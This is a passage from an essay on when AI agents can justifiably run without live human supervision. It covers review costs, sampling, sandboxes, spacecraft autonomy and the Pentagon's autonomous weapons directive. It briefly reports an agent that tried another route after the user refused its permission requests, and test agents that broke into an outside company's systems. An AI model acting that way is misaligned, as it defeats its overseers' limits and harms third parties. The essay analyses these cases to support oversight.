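The rules cut the number of requests per person from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time. Asking less often does not automatically make people more careful. Some of the approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone an airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not asked for but might well have wanted.

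Many users avoid the effort of reviewing an agent's requests by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that in 80 of them the user had approved all actions in advance, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 290 reports, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command that starts a script looks harmless but may delete everything. Describing the effect in the request would take developers some engineering work, but it would make each minute a user spent reviewing requests more useful.

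### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A supervisor earns $40 an hour and oversees 16 machines at once (a fan-out of 16), so supervision costs $2.50 per machine-hour. Without supervision, the machines cause an average of one $50,000 harm every 10,000 machine-hours, or $5 per machine-hour. The supervisor prevents half of these harms, which saves $2.50 per machine-hour, exactly the cost of supervision. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

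| Change | Cost per machine-hour | Saving per machine-hour | Cost divided by saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.50 | $2.50 | 1 |
| 43 machines per person | $0.93 | $2.50 | 0.4 |
| 4 machines per person | $10.00 | $2.50 | 4 |
| Supervisor earns $100 an hour | $6.25 | $2.50 | 2.5 |
| Harm is ten times rarer | $2.50 | $0.25 | 10 |
| Harm is ten times larger | $2.50 | $25.00 | 0.1 |
| Supervisor prevents 13.6% | $2.50 | $0.68 | 3.7 |
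| Supervisor prevents 90% | $2.50 | $4.50 | 0.6 |

An owner who only compares costs and savings would drop supervision whenever the ratio in the last column exceeds 1. Under the British test of gross disproportion, if three to one counts as gross, the owner must keep the supervisor who earns $100 an hour, at a loss, but may drop supervision in the rows with ratios of 3.7, 4 and 10.

Two of those three rows need qualification. If the supervisor prevents only 13.6% of the harms, the owner should first try to improve the supervision, for instance with shorter shifts or clearer requests. A machine with a fan-out of 4 needs help every few minutes, so it probably causes more harm when nobody is there, and supervising it would save more as well as cost more.

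Giving each supervisor more machines can be a false economy for the same reason. If one person supervises 32 machines, the cost falls to $1.25, but if that person then prevents a quarter of the harms instead of half, the saving also falls to $1.25. The ratio of saving to cost stays at 1 while more people get hurt.

The rate of harm is the hardest number to estimate. If a company has run its machines unsupervised for 10,000 hours without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as three accidents in 10,000 hours (at 95% confidence). At that rate, supervision would save $7.50 per machine-hour. A clean record over a short period therefore doesn't justify dropping supervision, though one over a million hours might.

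### When the work grows faster than the staff

The company that He and colleagues studied had three times the pull requests but one and a half times the reviewers. An organisation in that position can still use its existing staff in several ways.

An organisation can review a random sample of its agents' work. The precision of a sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the volume of work, so 400 randomly chosen results give the error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the agents produce 10,000 results or ten million. A reviewer who checks 5% of an agent's work has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a flaw that occurs 60 times, but only a 5% chance of catching a mistake that occurs once. Sampling therefore suits small, repeated errors that someone can correct afterwards, and gives almost no protection against a single disastrous payment.

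In those cases, people have to approve the action beforehand, and a company can limit the number of requests by asking only about actions that nobody can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests showing in each request whether the user could recover from the action, and requiring extra confirmation if not. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a cruder version of this idea that some coding tools already use. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, an enclosed area of the computer, and has to ask only before acting outside it.

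This needs a block that the agent cannot bypass. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent try another way to do the same thing, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Somebody also has to classify the actions correctly. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, while reading a private message looks harmless but cannot be undone.

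The simplest remedy is to run fewer agents. If each supervisor can look after 16 machines, a team of five can look after 80, and the eighty-first goes unsupervised unless the team grows or the machines improve. The owner loses the output of the machines that stay switched off. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review along with targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may go in without a human reviewer. Management at the company they studied had chosen the volume of output, so it could have let that volume grow only as fast as the reviewers could keep up.

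### Whether a cost can amount to an impossibility

Supervision can look impossible because the total is large, even when the cost per unit is moderate. Cursor's agents wrote a million lines of browser code in about a week. If a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, reviewing it all would take about 3,300 hours, or 20 people reading at all times for that week. At $80 an hour, that comes to about $270,000. Spending that much would be hard to justify for a demonstration nobody intends to use, but it is a small amount for a browser that millions of people would trust with their passwords.

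Card payments are a harder case. The American system that the Defense Science Board described handled more than 1,200 transactions a second. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, 36,000 people would have to be at work at once, at a cost of over $12 billion a year, or 33 cents per payment. If one payment in a thousand is a $100 fraud and the person catches half of them, the check saves an average of five cents per payment, so it costs nearly seven times what it saves. Human approval of every payment therefore seems out of the question, even though no single approval is difficult.

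Calling the check "impossible" is still misleading, because it hides the cost comparison behind the decision. If the average fraud were $10,000, the same 33 cents would be a bargain, but a bank that had called the check impossible would have no reason to reconsider it. The courts' word, "impracticable", is better because it leads people to ask what the cost was compared with. It also has to apply to every affordable form of supervision. People cannot approve each payment, but they can call customers about the few hundred most suspicious ones and study a sample of the rest.

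A shortage of people can also make supervision temporarily unavailable at any price. One company can hire experienced reviewers from another, but if every company uses agents to triple its output of code in the same year, there will not be enough reviewers, and training more takes several years. Wages would rise, and some firms would be unable to find anyone. They could still delay using the extra agents until reviewers were available.

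## What an exotic setting can justify about agents elsewhere

Live supervision is unavailable in some places, such as a capsule falling towards Mars or a vehicle on a long dive under an ice shelf. Anyone who argues from these places to agents that work alone in an office still has to show that the work is worth doing without a supervisor, that no narrower machine can do it well enough, and that whatever justified the choice in those places also holds in the office.

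An invented example shows why each condition matters. Suppose a survey vehicle and a program that pays invoices each come in two versions, one that follows fixed instructions and one that is an agent and makes its own plans. The scores are on an arbitrary scale and, for simplicity, are the same for both jobs.

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Cost of supervisor | Total under the ice | Total in the office |
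|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the work undone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed instructions | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent acting alone | 90 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent with a supervisor | 90 | 10 | 15 | Not available | 65 |

The lack of a communications link under the ice rules out supervision but doesn't improve any of the other options. Letting the agent act alone is therefore the best choice there. In an office, the same agent acting alone gets the same score, but a supervised agent does better.

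The result also depends on how reliable the agent is. If its expected harm when acting alone were 50, it would score only 40, and fixed instructions would be better even under the ice. If the harm were 20, it would score 70 and beat the supervised agent in the office too. The owner could then reasonably let it work alone there, but only because supervision would lose more value than it saved, a reason unrelated to the ice.

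### How much freedom remote machines get

Space agencies have run machines that they could not supervise live for more than 60 years, and have mostly given them very little discretion. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, a mid-2000s paper by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues at NASA and the robotics company TRACLabs, describes the usual method. Engineers send a spacecraft a list of commands with exact times, for example to switch a thruster on and then off 2.3 seconds later. If conditions differ from what the list assumes, the spacecraft abandons the list and does almost nothing until new commands arrive from Earth. So a machine that nobody can supervise live does not have to be intelligent, provided it has a safe state in which to wait.

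Freed and colleagues wanted spacecraft to receive goals, such as keeping a camera pointed at a target while it takes pictures. Software on board would work out which thrusters to fire and could correct for unexpected drift. They thought this was necessary wherever people, complicated equipment or changing natural conditions made events hard to predict. But they reported that mission managers usually considered such software too risky to fly.

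The most ambitious exception was Remote Agent, on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which launched in October 1998. Its design resembled that of today's AI agents. According to NASA, a planner turned broad goals into flexible plans, and a second program broke each plan into commands and checked that they had worked. A third program identified faults and suggested repairs, and if those failed, the system could make a new plan.

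The designers meant Remote Agent to control the spacecraft for the whole mission, but managers gave it only partial control for two weeks, when nothing critical was happening. During the test, in May 1999, a timing error froze the program that carried out the plans. Researchers had earlier used mathematical checks to find several such errors that ordinary testing had missed, but this one was in a different part of the software. Engineers on the ground stopped the experiment, found the cause and completed the test a few days later. They had enough time and contact with the spacecraft to do this because of the managers' restriction, which the designers had not wanted.

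Freed and colleagues found the managers' distrust understandable. Software that makes complicated decisions is hard to inspect, it often comes from a research project or is flying for the first time, and nobody can test it on hundreds of practice missions. They noted that designers find flaws in airliner automation too, but these rarely cause a disaster because the safety margins are large, a pilot can take over at once, and abandoning a flight has minor consequences. They concluded that the best source of trust is probably a long record of use by many different people.

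Managers have since come to trust some of this software. When Freed and colleagues wrote, NASA had allowed planning software on its Earth Observing-1 satellite only after the satellite had finished its main mission. The software then ran the satellite's observations for more than a decade. NASA's DART probe steered itself for the last four hours before it hit a small asteroid in 2022. Perseverance's navigation software evaluated about 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year. In each case, people chose the goal and the software did a narrow job it had done many times, in simulation or in flight.

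NASA has also used language models, though more cautiously. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. The models ran on Earth and worked from the same pictures and maps that human planners use. Engineers made small changes to the routes after looking at ground-level pictures that the models had not seen. Before sending the commands to Mars, they ran them through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables. Two drives are too few to show how reliable the models are, but NASA used the most general software for the part of the work that people could most easily check.

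A robot in space is not necessarily hard to supervise, either. Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide, flies around inside the International Space Station. Flight controllers upload a plan approved in advance, and Astrobee carries it out by itself. When something goes wrong, it can stop, end the task or return to its dock, so it can wait safely. The station is only about 400 km up and has a crew on board, so controllers can intervene from the ground and several people can stop the robot.

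Engineers consider more than distance when deciding how much freedom to give a robot. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people from different space companies in November 2023. One described a mission with a delay of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes, so human supervision would be too slow. The same person said that running a large fleet without automation would take thousands of people and be "impossible", though the obstacle in that case is cost.

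Other factors pushed the companies toward more human control. Computers that can survive in space are often too weak to run complicated decision-making software, so people on the ground make those decisions. One company planned to rely heavily on human control in its first mission and use the data to automate later ones. Another let people abort an operation to win trust, although an abort at the wrong moment could add to the risk. Five interviews cannot show how common any of this is, but they suggest that remoteness alone does not decide how much autonomy a machine gets.

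### What the Pentagon's rule allows

Weapons are the other main source of exotic examples. The United States has had a public rule for them since 2012, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09. It divides weapons by who chooses the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

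The 2012 text required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle would not choose new targets if its communications failed. A drone that lost contact could finish its attack on the truck its pilot had picked, but it could not pick another.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier text, does not contain this clause, but other provisions have some of the same effect. The 2023 text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon also has a mode in which it selects targets itself, it needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, unless it is exempt. Weapons must also finish an attack within a time and an area that match their commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get an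 operator's input.

The change is smaller than it looks, because under the 2012 text, senior officials could also approve weapons outside its standard categories. So a weapon that chose new targets after losing contact needed special permission then, and in most cases it still does. The current text no longer includes the explicit instruction to designers about what a weapon must do when its link fails. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, did not mention the deletion when he listed the most significant changes (Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

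Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which such an instruction would help. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The operator selected the formation, but the text does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for its tanks one by one. The operator can decide if the link still works, but otherwise the designers have to decide beforehand.

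The directive's best-known exception covers weapons that have to react too fast for a person to approve each shot. It exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. The exemption applies only if an operator can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, the defence is local, and the targets are objects such as missiles or drones, not people.

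Emil Michael's laser, which protects sleeping soldiers from drones, would fit this exemption if someone stayed awake to stop it if necessary. His interceptor in orbit probably would not, because it would defend a whole country instead of one base. It would then need the senior review, where it would make sense to discuss what happens if the interceptor mistakes a satellite launch for an attack.

The exemption has grown. The 2012 version required the weapon to be at the place it defended, so that people there could reach it and switch it off by hand. The 2023 version drops this requirement. It also adds an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and, as Scharre points out, does not require the attack on them to be time-critical or come in large numbers. An exemption first justified by a shortage of time now covers some cases where time may not be short. If an exemption can outgrow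 its justification within one carefully written military rule, this is likely to happen faster when people apply a battlefield example to office work.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and that the phrase appears nowhere in the text. His office in the Pentagon rewrote the directive for 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and he argues that people can exercise this judgment before a weapon is launched.

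Horowitz's main example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended American warships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but switches it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are approaching than a person can follow. The gun then fires by itself. Horowitz also imagines a missile that uses AI to find enemy aircraft where communications do not work. Nobody can supervise it or call it back after launch, but a commander has authorised the attack and an operator has fired the missile. In both examples, people approve a plan in advance.

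Horowitz advocates faster development and thinks misunderstandings of the directive are holding the armed forces back, but even he does not think the same degree of autonomy suits every weapon. He finds it easier to imagine autonomous attacks on ships and planes than on individual people. An autonomous tank would probably need much more human oversight, because it could encounter many different situations and targets. His rule of thumb is that autonomy works best on a "clean" battlefield, where little is present except the target.

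Human Rights Watch objects that the directive leaves too much open because nobody has defined an "appropriate" level of judgment and officials can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. In 2012 all three reviewing officials had to ask for a waiver together, but now any one of them can. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The armed forces might have built no weapon that needed it, or the exemptions might have covered all the weapons they wanted.

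The directive's 2023 text may soon change again. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The deadline passed in September.

International rules are even less settled. Experts from the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, have discussed autonomous weapons for years but, according to Just Security, still disagree about how to define them. The countries are due to hold a review conference in Geneva in November 2026.

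### What is different in an office

The directive applies only to weapons and excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it offers no direct support for software agents in offices. Its approach, like that of the space agencies, can still be compared with the way people use ordinary agents.

| | Mars landing | Phalanx in automatic mode | AI agent in an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Impossible | A veto, with seconds to use it | Available at a price |
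| Safe to pause | No | No, during an attack | Usually |
| Task | One landing, planned for years | Shooting at incoming objects | Whatever the user asks for |
| Who might be harmed | Nobody | Friendly aircraft and nearby ships | Customers, colleagues and strangers |
| Evidence that it works | Years of tests for one event | Decades of use | Often a few months with the current model |

People accept a landing or an automatic gun without live approval for the reasons in the first two rows. Neither reason applies to most software agents, because they run where communication links work and can stop between steps.

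Even if supervising some office agent really were impossible, the example of Mars would not show that the agent was safe to run. A landing on Mars is tolerable without supervision partly because nobody lives there. If the guidance software fails, NASA loses a rover. An AI agent on the internet works among other people's money, records and computers, a setting very unlike Horowitz's clean battlefield. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company.

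Airline passengers can trust automation because a pilot can take over and a flight can turn back with little trouble. Both protections are unusually easy to provide for an office agent. It can hand its work to a person mid-task, and if it gives up on a report at midnight, somebody can finish it in the morning. An owner who lets the agent run unwatched gives up protections that the engineers of a Mars lander want but cannot have.

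The exotic examples also justify autonomy in ordinary jobs with the same short deadlines and lack of a safe state to wait in, such as defending a network from an intruder. But they justify it only for the urgent task. Phalanx in automatic mode, for example, fires at what is coming towards the ship and does not choose the ship's course or order more ammunition.

### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of autonomous agents might answer that the exotic settings need general intelligence, not a list of narrow functions. Nobody can predict everything a probe might meet in the ocean under Europa's ice, so to cope there it would have to notice the unexpected, form plans and repair itself. Once engineers had built such a machine, its software would be useful everywhere.

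This is a good reason to develop capable, general software. It is a much weaker reason to let that software act without a supervisor, because software that can act alone doesn't have to be allowed to. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets and, by the company's account, carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to decide whether to attack. Developers could similarly let an agent built for Europa work alone under the ice but require it to ask before making payments in an office.

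So far, general AI has mostly moved from ordinary settings to exotic ones. Companies built language models for ordinary users on Earth, where computing power is plentiful, and NASA then used one to plan two drives. The company's preference for human control in its first space missions also suggests a sensible order, in which engineers can learn how an agent behaves while people are able to watch it, and send it beyond their reach later.

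Another reply is that competition sets deadlines as real as nature's. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems for all the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Horowitz adds that American forces are preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which communications may be unreliable. An army that can act only when every pilot has a good link could lose such a war.

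The reply justifies machines that can finish an attack after the enemy has cut the link, and automatic defences against attacks that come too fast. But Hegseth's complaint was about how slowly the armed forces develop and buy equipment, and buying drones sooner does not require removing their operators. The directive also shows that a military facing this pressure can still keep limits. Scharre reads its 2023 wording to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and place. Many companies that face much weaker competition set no such limits on the agents they leave running.

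The last reply is that a rare setting can still matter. A missile attack on a city may never happen, but an automatic defence against one has to work if it does. If the defence had a one in 1,000 chance each year of saving 100,000 lives, it would save an average of 100 lives a year. It would deserve careful design even if every other machine in the country had a supervisor.

Even if 99% of unsupervised machines lack supervision only because of its cost, the other 1% may include the most important ones, so a total ban on machines that act without live supervision would be a mistake. But the importance of missile defence is a reason only to build a missile defence. It does not make an agent that answers a company's email more valuable, just as an ambulance's need to pass red lights does not excuse a late commuter who does the same.

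Michael answered that nobody can predict all the exceptions the military will need. The directive suggests a way around this. It describes the features an exempt weapon must have rather than listing every weapon that may act alone, refers most other autonomous weapons to senior officials, and provides a waiver for emergencies. Officials can therefore write a rule that covers a particular laser without foreseeing it. The waiver and the spread of the exemption show that such a rule needs monitoring, but it at least sets limits, which a general permission would not.

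A company could write a similar rule for its own agents. An agent that looks after an office building might close a valve without asking when a pipe bursts at night, because waiting would cause more flooding and the caretaker can reopen the valve in the morning. The agent would have to ask before hiring a plumber to replace the pipes.
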